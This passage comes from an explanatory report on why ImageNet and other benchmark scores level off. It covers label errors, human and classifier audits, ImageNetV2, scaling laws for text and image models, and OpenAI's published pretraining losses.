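Classifiers can learn these labelling mistakes because people labelled the training photographs in the same way as the test photographs. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. EVA-02's results imply that it also matched the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled images that had a valid alternative label.

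Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points. It raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model, by 5.1 points, but only to 77.6%. One possible reason is that EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling habits and GPT-5.4 had not. Another is that the annotators could see suggestions from vision-language models as they worked, which may have nudged the new labels towards such models' answers. The annotators were also not experts on animal species, so some of their corrections are probably wrong, and 87.9% is an estimate.

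### Mistakes that survive a human check

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) scored people and classifiers by multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it names any ImageNet class present in the picture. Three of the researchers first reviewed every distinct answer that 72 classifiers had given on about 40,000 images. Five of the team then trained for the task with a guide of about 400 pages, and each labelled 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 newer ones, taking a median of 26 seconds per image.

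On the ImageNet images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best classifier scored 95.5%. This measure is stricter than the top-5 rule used for the 5.1% human error rate. By this measure, all five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the classifiers of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

People made most of their errors on animals, especially dogs. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, Shankar and colleagues found that the best person scored 99.1% and the best classifier 95.0%. All five people were researchers on the project, and three had seen the images more than six months earlier, so their scores are not an estimate of how ordinary people would do. But the two who had not seen the images also beat the best classifier.

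Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong classifier, ViT-3B, made on the roughly 20,000 ImageNet images in this collection. ViT-3B is a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. A panel of five looked at each apparent mistake, researched difficult cases and debated disagreements. In one case, ViT-3B had classified an ordinary-looking yellow car as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the classifier was right.

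After the review, 378 mistakes remained. About 41% were "major", meaning that someone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. Most of the others were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog.

| What counts as an error | ViT-3B's error rate |
|---|---|
| Any answer other than the original label | 10.5% |
| Any answer outside the 2020 list of correct labels | 3.7% |
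| Any answer that the 2022 panel judged wrong | 2.1% |
| Only the major mistakes | About 0.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the top row covers all 50,000 images and the other rows cover only the reviewed subset. Still, the classifier's top-1 error falls by about four-fifths when people check its answers.

The same review suggests that classifiers were still improving while top-1 accuracy flattened. Greedy Soups, a classifier from 2022, had a top-1 error of 9.1%, only 13% lower than ViT-3B's, but it made 34% fewer confirmed mistakes (249 compared with 378). On the 1,000 images that people had labelled, Greedy Soups scored 98.6% and the best person scored 97.4%. That person was still slightly ahead on objects, by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image.

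These audits probably understate the classifiers' errors. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only answers that differed from the accepted labels, so they missed cases where a classifier repeated a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues checked every image, and by their labels EVA-02 is still wrong 8.6% of the time. Two-thirds of those errors are on images that ImageNet had mislabelled. On images with a correct original label, EVA-02 is wrong about 3% of the time, not far from the panel's 2.1% for ViT-3B.

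The audits thus have roughly similar results for well-labelled images and different results for the rest. A classifier that repeats a wrong label makes a real mistake, but ImageNet's training labels contain the same kinds of error, and its test counts the answer as correct. A classifier that learned to avoid such mistakes would lose top-1 accuracy. Accuracy therefore levelled off near 90% mostly because of the test, whichever audit one accepts.

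### New photographs of the same categories

A test can also stop measuring progress because researchers have tuned their classifiers to its particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by rebuilding the test. They took photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. They gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions and chose ten images for each category. The resulting set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2.

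Classifiers scored roughly 11 to 14 points lower on it. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Years of tuning on the old images would be a natural explanation, but then later classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. The scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

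with both accuracies in percentage points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had recorded how many workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, and they built other versions of the test from photographs that more workers had picked. In the main version, workers had picked the average image 73% of the time, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on ImageNet. With images that workers had picked 93% of the time, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet. Both versions used correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, so a choice that looks minor moved the average score by 14 points. The level at which scores flatten is partly an accident of which photographs the builders kept.

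Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the line is so straight. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. If a classifier gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy on the whole test is

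$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

A test with a higher mean difficulty lowers every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, as happened here. It also lowers a strong classifier's score by fewer points than that of a classifier near 50%, because $\Phi$ flattens as accuracy approaches 100%. The smaller drop for later classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they had become more robust. The quantity inside $\Phi$ fell by 0.31 for AlexNet and by 0.36 for the best classifier.

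On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, the five labellers in the 2020 experiment scored within one point of their ImageNet results, while classifiers lost 5 to 8 points of multi-label accuracy. The best classifier's error rose from 4.5% to 10.4%. On objects alone, it scored 89.1% on the new photographs, compared with 99.8% for the best person. This is the clearest evidence in this period that classifiers had a real weakness, since a system with human-like vision would have scored about the same on both sets.

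Training on more data did not remove the weakness. The best classifier was trained on about a billion Instagram photographs and still lost 5.9 points, compared with 8.4 for ResNet-50, a much smaller network from 2015.

Bad labels in ImageNetV2 could explain some of the original drop, but probably not most of what remains. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and judged that 47 were not real mistakes, close to the 44% they had found on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabelled. They counted images where two models agreed with each other but not with the label, and assumed that models make shared mistakes no more often on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 is a reason to doubt that assumption.

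ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, makes a much bigger change by showing objects in a wide variety of real-life settings, including many that ImageNet seldom covers. Beyer and colleagues treat it separately from the question of ImageNet's labels, because its photographs differ so much from the ones that classifiers trained on. A low ObjectNet score can show that a classifier depends on familiar settings, but it cannot explain why ImageNet scores stopped rising. Volkov and colleagues used the same two-model method to check ObjectNet's labels, and estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 images they examined are mislabelled.

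### Background, style and shape

Classifiers often rely on an object's surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut 96,051 labelled objects out of ImageNet photographs, leaving crops that covered a third of the original picture on average. The classifier EVA-02 fell from 91.4% accuracy on whole images to 58.0% on the crops. Gemma 4, a vision-language model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, which put it slightly ahead of EVA-02. The crops are a stricter test, because naming any one of the objects in a whole image counts as correct, and some crops are tiny. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on larger crops that kept as much background as possible without including another labelled object. Nobody has tested people on the crops, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to machines.

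Classifiers are also less accurate on toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects, though the gap is smaller for stronger classifiers. EfficientNetV2's accuracy was 9.8 points lower on the 410 images of this kind than on all single-label images, and EVA-02's was 4.2 points lower.

People and models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which people and convolutional networks sorted images into 16 categories. The networks tended to fail on the same images as one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. Shankar and colleagues found a similar difference among their 2,000 images. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects such as a cup and a nail.

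A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 suggests that shape is part of the difference. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that a team led by Biyu He at New York University separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects, then showed the images to people and to more than 200 neural networks. The networks did worse than people when overall shape was the only cue. Networks can do well on ordinary photographs by linking textures and local details to categories, which would explain how they can score high on ImageNet despite this weakness.

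Voss calls the problem structural and says that more data or larger models would not solve it. The experiment he describes does not establish this. A deficit across 200 networks shows only that the weakness is common among existing designs. Voss gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how far the largest networks had narrowed the gap.

### Plateaus on other benchmarks

ImageNet is one test, so its history is not enough to establish whether vision benchmarks in general level off sooner than language benchmarks. Ott and colleagues came closest to checking this. From their collection of thousands of benchmarks, they took the 654 with enough results and sorted 1,079 curves of the best score over time by shape. They found that 460 curves rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump.

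Their survey does not settle the question, because it reports the three groups for vision and language together and does not separate saturation from stagnation in the group that flattened. The researchers also mention that people may have lost interest in the benchmark. This is unlikely for ImageNet, since Volkov and colleagues still describe its top-1 accuracy as the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition.

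Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks with new results stopped growing in 2020, and that the halt was more marked for language than for vision. That year, 432 language benchmarks and 1,100 vision benchmarks were active. These figures measure how much testing researchers did, not how close models came to human scores. Ott and colleagues also estimated that the database they used held only about a third of record results.

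The 2026 study of saturation by Akhtar and colleagues covers only text benchmarks, so it does not compare the domains either. It found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old were saturated by its measure, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

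The five highest ImageNet scores that Vasudevan and colleagues list run from 91.0% down to 89.5%. On the index from Akhtar and colleagues, these scores give 0.75, which is in the range labelled high saturation. But the gap of 1.5 points is eight times the noise expected from the ordinary formula for sampling error with 50,000 images. ImageNet could still rank the classifiers of 2022 with little random error, but its labels had made the ranking a poor guide to which classifier recognised images best.

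## 2020 to 2026: How text and image models improve with scale

ImageNet accuracy flattened even as developers trained larger classifiers on more photographs. Scaling laws help estimate how much improvement the extra scale should have brought. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error or loss falls as its size, training data or computing power (compute) grows. Since 2020, researchers have fitted much the same formula to text and image models, which makes it possible to compare the two without human baselines.

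The fits suggest that ImageNet error was close to a floor by 2021, but they give no good reason to think that image models gain less from scale than text models. It is less clear whether larger vision-language models are better at visual perception, because the models in the main test scored too low for the results to show much.

### The formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss for that token is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Image models can learn in the same way, with the brightness of one colour in one pixel as a token.

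The usual scaling law for loss is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L(C)$ is the lowest loss that a developer can reach with compute $C$. The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which more compute does not remove. It exists because text and pictures are partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain whether "She painted the door" continues with "blue" or "green".

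The other term is the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove. $C_0$ is the amount of compute at which the reducible loss equals one nat. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies it by $10^{-\alpha}$, which removes 11% of it if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and 37% if $\alpha$ is 0.2. Researchers also use the formula with the number of parameters or the amount of data in place of compute.

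Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the absolute gains get smaller. When plotted against compute, the curve looks like a plateau even if the model is improving exactly as the formula predicts.

### Why benchmark scores do not follow loss evenly

Benchmark scores can stay flat and then jump while a model's loss falls smoothly, because a benchmark usually gives a point only when the right answer is the model's top choice. Suppose the probability of the right option on a multiple-choice question rises from 5% to 30%. The loss on that answer falls by 1.8 nats, but the model may still choose another option. If the probability then rises from 30% to 55%, the loss falls by only 0.6 nats, but the right option is now certain to be the model's top choice and earn the point.

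Loss is an average over everything in the test data, most of which has nothing to do with a given benchmark, so benchmark results can keep improving after loss levels off. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict the pixels of 32-by-32-pixel images, then fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet photographs of the same size. As the models grew, pixel prediction levelled off near its irreducible loss, but classification error kept falling along a power law, a formula in which error is proportional to a fixed power of model size.

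A model can get much better at recognising objects while its total loss changes by only a tenth of a percent, because an object's category is a tiny part of the information in a picture. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The irreducible loss for a small picture in the study is an estimated 6,806 nats, nearly all of it detail that has no bearing on the category.

### Text: Kaplan's exponents and Hoffmann's correction

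Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts exclude the table that turns tokens into numbers. The researchers varied one limit on performance at a time and fitted a power law to each.

| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
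|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% |

The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening, so their formula includes no term for irreducible loss, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

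"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) gave advice on how to spend compute that turned out to be wrong. It concluded that, for compute $C$, the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

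Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased their results towards large models with short training. The corrected rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers train small models for longer because they are cheaper to run.

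To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion compared with 280 billion) and about four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. Its score was 66% of the way from random guessing to the estimated expert score.

Their fitted formula has separate terms for parameters $N$ and tokens $D$, and it includes an irreducible loss:

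$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Gopher, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, so the predicted loss is 1.99. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's, and it scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

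*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the Chinchilla scaling formula and found that the published confidence intervals for the formula's constants were far too narrow. Its own fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for training data. This fit still supports the original advice to scale parameters and training data at about the same rate.

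Including an irreducible loss makes the exponents much larger. If a developer divides compute optimally, the two-term formula implies that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the exponents for parameters and data. The resulting exponent is about 0.15 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.18 with the refitted ones, compared with Kaplan's 0.05. Kaplan's formula describes the whole loss, while Hoffmann's exponent applies only to the reducible part, which falls faster, so the difference does not mean that text models had become three times better at using compute.

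### The same formula for images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues trained transformers of nearly identical design on images, video and mathematics problems, and took the text results from earlier work. The formula fitted every kind of data. Compute here is measured in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days.

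| Data | What one token is | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word or part of a word | Too far off to estimate | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | One colour value | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | One colour value | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | One colour value | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
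| Images, 64×64 pixels, as 256 codes | One code for a patch | 4.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Images, 64×64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | One code for a patch | 3.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Video, 16 frames | One code for a patch | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | One character | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The irreducible losses in different rows can't be compared directly, because their tokens hold different amounts of data. The losses therefore don't show that mathematics is easy and images are hard. A model that guessed evenly among the 256 possible values of a colour would have a loss of 5.5 nats, while one that guessed evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Kaplan's text vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

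The 64×64 images show the problem most clearly, because both rows are for the same pictures. Another network first compressed each picture into a grid of codes. With 256 codes per picture, the irreducible loss is 4.09 nats per token and 1,047 per picture. With 1,024 codes, it is 3.17 nats per token and 3,246 per picture. The finer grid looks easier to predict when loss is measured per token, but its loss per picture is about three times as high.

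Exponents do not depend on units in this way, so they are better for comparing domains. The exponents in the table are two to four times as large for image models as for text models, but most of that difference arises because the text fit leaves out irreducible loss. Hoffmann's estimate for text, which includes it, is 0.15, in the middle of the range for images.

Earlier work found similar results. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a study by Hestness and colleagues that measured how error falls as training data increases in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and depended mostly on the domain. Another study in the review allowed for an error floor and found larger exponents, 0.3 and 0.7, which again suggests that much of the variation comes from how researchers fit the curve.

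The image results do suggest trouble at larger scales, because the compute exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.10 as pictures grew from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels. Henighan and colleagues estimated how much compute would bring the reducible loss down to one nat per picture, at which point the model would fit the data nearly perfectly. The estimate was 1,900 petaflop-days for 8×8 pictures, about half of what GPT-3 took. It rose to 17 billion petaflop-days for 16×16 pictures and $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ for 32×32 pictures, which is far out of reach. Photographs of ordinary size have thousands of times more pixels than an 8×8 picture.

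But understanding a picture does not require predicting every pixel, which people cannot do either. The falling exponent is a poor guide to how well models will recognise objects. In the same experiments, object recognition kept improving after pixel prediction had levelled off.

### An error floor for image classifiers

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, fitted a scaling law directly to ImageNet error. They trained vision transformers with between 5 million and 1.8 billion parameters on up to three billion photographs, most of them from a private Google collection with automatically generated labels. They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet. The best results for each amount of compute followed the formula

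$$E = 0.09 + 0.26\,(C + 0.01)^{-0.35}$$

where $E$ is the top-1 error and $C$ is compute in days of work by one core of a Google TPUv3 chip. The 0.01 only matters for tiny amounts of compute, where it stops the predicted error from growing without limit. The 0.09 is the error floor. Zhai and colleagues' constants make it possible to work out what each tenfold increase should buy.

| Compute (core-days) | Predicted top-1 error | Gain from the last tenfold increase (points) |
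|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | – |
| 10 | 20.6% | 14.3 |
| 100 | 14.2% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| No limit | 9.0% | – |

The exponent of 0.35 is high, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 55% of the error above the floor. But by 10,000 core-days, only one percentage point of that error remains. The largest model, ViT-G/14, used more compute than that and reached 90.45% accuracy. According to the formula, reaching 91% would take unlimited compute.

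Later classifiers reached the 0.09 floor by other means, so the floor is an estimate for one type of model and one way of training it. Zhai and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other models or larger scales. Rounding alone makes the 0.09 uncertain by half a percentage point either way.

Faulty labels in ImageNet probably account for much of the error floor, but training data also matters. Zhai and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple classifier to ten labelled examples per category. On the same test images and labels, the floor for this method was 12% for models trained on the private photographs and 24% for models trained on at most 13 million public ones. An "irreducible" error can therefore fall when researchers change the training data, even if more compute on the old data would not lower it.

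As ImageNet scores levelled off, larger classifiers kept getting better at unfamiliar photographs, where they had more room to improve. ViT-G/14 scored 2.2 points higher than the 2019 classifier Noisy Student on ImageNet, and 3.1 points higher on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the test with new photographs. It beat BiT-L, also from 2019, by almost 12 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, but by only 0.3 points on ImageNet with corrected labels.

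Scaling laws for image models can also predict accurately when the extrapolation is short. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted the same type of formula to models trained on captioned images rather than ImageNet's labels. The formula predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 77.7% for one model left out of the fit, which scored 78.4%, and 80.1% for a larger one, which scored 79.5%.

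### How large models had to be

Strong image classifiers have been much smaller than the best-known language models. It is tempting to conclude that vision needs fewer parameters than language.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 56.4% on ImageNet |
| BERT | 2018 | 340 million | Passed the human F1 score on SQuAD |
| Noisy Student | 2019 | 480 million | 88.4% on ImageNet |
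| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 43.9% on MMLU |
| DeBERTa | 2021 | 1.5 billion | Passed the human average on SuperGLUE |
| ViT-G/14 | 2021 | 1.8 billion | 90.5% on ImageNet |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 67.5% on MMLU |

The parameter counts in the table mostly reflect how broad the tasks are. The language models BERT and DeBERTa passed human baselines with about as many parameters as the best image classifiers had. Their developers fine-tuned them for specific tests, as Google did with ViT-G/14. GPT-3 and Chinchilla had to answer questions on 57 subjects without such fine-tuning, a broader task than any image classifier has faced, so they needed more parameters to store facts about subjects such as law and medicine.

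Comparing parameter counts cannot show whether image generators are more efficient than language models, because it is hard to say what level of language ability matches a given level of skill at making pictures. Some image generators with about a billion parameters produce convincing pictures, but people forgive a picture with the wrong number of objects more readily than a paragraph with an arithmetic mistake.

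*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) describes ViT-22B, a Google image model with about 12 times as many parameters as ViT-G/14. It scored 89.5% on ImageNet with a simple classifier on top and no fine-tuning of the network itself, so its score is not directly comparable with the 90.5% that ViT-G/14 reached with fine-tuning. Still, the lack of improvement is what one would expect if the error rate were near a floor.

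The extra size seems to have helped in a way that ImageNet accuracy does not measure. Researchers can test whether a network relies on shape or texture by showing it pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People go by shape about 96% of the time. Most earlier networks did so 20% to 30% of the time, and a version of ViT-22B did so 87% of the time. This is some evidence that larger models can overcome the weakness with shapes that He's team found, although the two experiments measured different things.

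### Whether images need more data per parameter

The formulas in Henighan and colleagues' study also give the best model size for a given amount of compute, $C$. In every domain, the best number of parameters grows roughly as $C^{0.7}$, and they took this as a sign that text and images are alike. But the exponent only describes how the balance between parameters and data changes with scale, and the balance itself differs a lot between domains.

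For one petaflop-day of training compute, fits by Henighan and colleagues put the best model size at about 1.3 billion parameters for text and about 0.2 billion for 32×32 images. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the text model would have about 9 training tokens per parameter and the image model about 330. Models for the other image formats would have between about 150 and 210. The text figure is too low because of a bias that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected, and their rule of 20 tokens per parameter would narrow the gap. However, Henighan and colleagues used a similar method for images, so the right figure for images may be higher too.

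The vision transformer ViT-G/14 was also trained on a large amount of data for its size. It processed about 20 billion images, with each photograph used about seven times. It divides an image into 256 patches and treats each as a token, so it processed around 2,800 tokens per parameter. Zhai and colleagues showed that large models benefited from more images, but not that this ratio was the best. When the training set grew from 30 million photographs to three billion, the score of a model with 5.5 million parameters on the ten-example test rose from 51.6% to 52.1%. The score of a model with 303 million parameters rose from 67.2% to 81.5% with the same increase in data.

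One likely reason is that a classifier gets less training signal from each patch than a language model gets from each word. A language model is trained on its prediction at every token, while a classifier is trained on one set of predictions for the whole photograph.

More recent studies make the comparison fairer by training one model on both text and images. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) fitted a separate curve for each in such a model and found that vision needs considerably more data than language, while language benefits more from extra parameters. Given this result and the older fits, images probably need more data per parameter than text, but how much more depends on whether one counts pixels, patches or whole pictures.

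Joint training can succeed even when it needs more data. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on text and images from the start. The loss followed scaling laws much like those for text alone. Models that took image patches directly did as well as models with a separate, pretrained image network.

Vision models can keep improving as they grow, even when they are trained without text. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained image models with up to 7 billion parameters on web pictures without captions, then connected them to a language model to answer questions about images. Scores were still rising at the largest size and matched those of models trained with captions.

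### Tests of perception in larger vision-language models

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that scale does not help perception. It tests ten visual tasks that need little knowledge, such as reading a clock, following a tangled line, assembling a jigsaw and finding a hidden shape. Each task has 50 multiple-choice questions. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3, while the best of 20 vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 67.3.

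Wang and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model and reported a "Scaling Law Paradox": adding parameters did not bring steady gains. Their scores for open models, whose sizes are public, include these five families:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4, 8, 30 | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8, 72, 110 | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 |
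| LLaVA-OneVision | 7, 72 | 29.4, 33.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 2, 7 | 24.8, 25.4 |

In all five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest, by between 0.6 and 6 points. With 500 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the drops from one size to the next could be due to chance. The overall effect of size is weak, which is consistent with scaling laws, since they predict smaller and smaller gains from each extra billion parameters.

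The clearest reversal is in Qwen3-VL, where the 30-billion-parameter model applies only about 3 billion parameters to each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter version does. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network at a time. This is a simpler explanation for the reversal than the one Wang and colleagues propose, that a stronger language component reasons too much about simple pictures.

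A larger problem is that the open models scored so low. Several were close to 25, the score expected from guessing if the questions have four options. Wang and colleagues say that many open models did no better than chance on the line-following tasks. A test that is too hard cannot show improvement, as happened when small versions of GPT-3 all scored about 25% on MMLU. Perception may not improve with scale, or these models may be too weak for the improvement to show, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

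Among the stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 40.1 and its GPT-5 scored 67.3. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and it also changed the training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 27-point gain came from scale.

The effect of scale also depends on which part of the model grows. A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, and a language model, which processes them. All three LLaVA-NeXT models have the same encoder, so comparing them shows the effect of a larger language model, but not of a larger encoder or more training images.

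*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reported a contrary result for models that work through a problem by generating a series of images. The researchers trained models with 7.6 million to 458 million parameters and measured the error in each new image. On tasks with text, such as multiplication and factual questions, the error fell as $N^{-0.360}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. On a curve-tracing task, it fell as $N^{-0.340}$. Ten times the parameters would cut the error by 56% on the text tasks and 54% on curve tracing.

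Curve tracing is close to the ability on which KidVis found vision-language models weakest. The researchers also tested their formulas by fitting them to models of up to 130 million parameters and predicting the error of the largest model. The actual error was 2% below the prediction on text and 8% above it on curves, so progress on the visual task may have started to fall slightly behind. The models were small and had been trained on these tasks, and curve tracing is only one visual task. Still, the result shows that a transformer can learn to trace curves and gets better at it as it grows.

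### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Most developers keep their models' losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexities, or losses per token, on a sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in the models' training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76.

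Loss fell very unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI describes this drop as a steep acceleration in 2026. The scaling formula instead predicts ever smaller gains if compute grows tenfold at regular intervals.

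The acceleration is consistent with the formula, because the formula's constants describe one way of training. Better methods or data can lower $C_0$ or raise $\alpha$, which shifts the whole curve. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems that helped design the newest models.

Text models improved greatly on benchmarks between 2023 and late 2025, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning does not lower the measured loss.

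Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, so each token now covers slightly more text and is harder to predict. Unless the company corrected for this, the change would have hidden some real improvement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

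The record is also hard to compare with other laboratories' results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no such figures are available from them. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy. OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss of its code, so it cannot tell how much of the remaining 0.76 a better model could remove.

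No laboratory appears to have published a comparable series for images. Henighan and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues each measured many models at one time, but neither study followed a company's successive models over several years. Many vision-language models learn only to predict the text that goes with a picture, so they have no image loss to record. The only long-running records for images are benchmark scores, which have problems with labels, baselines and selection. A loss curve would help to separate these problems from the models' own progress.

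## 2021 to 2023: Forecasts for language and vision tests, and the results

A scaling law can predict how far a model's loss will fall with more compute, but not when a developer will publish a model with a particular benchmark score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on two text benchmarks and two benchmarks for image or video classifiers. His contest is a rare record of what people expected in both domains. By mid-2022 both text scores were far above the forecasts, while the two vision scores were close to them.

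### The contest and its benchmarks

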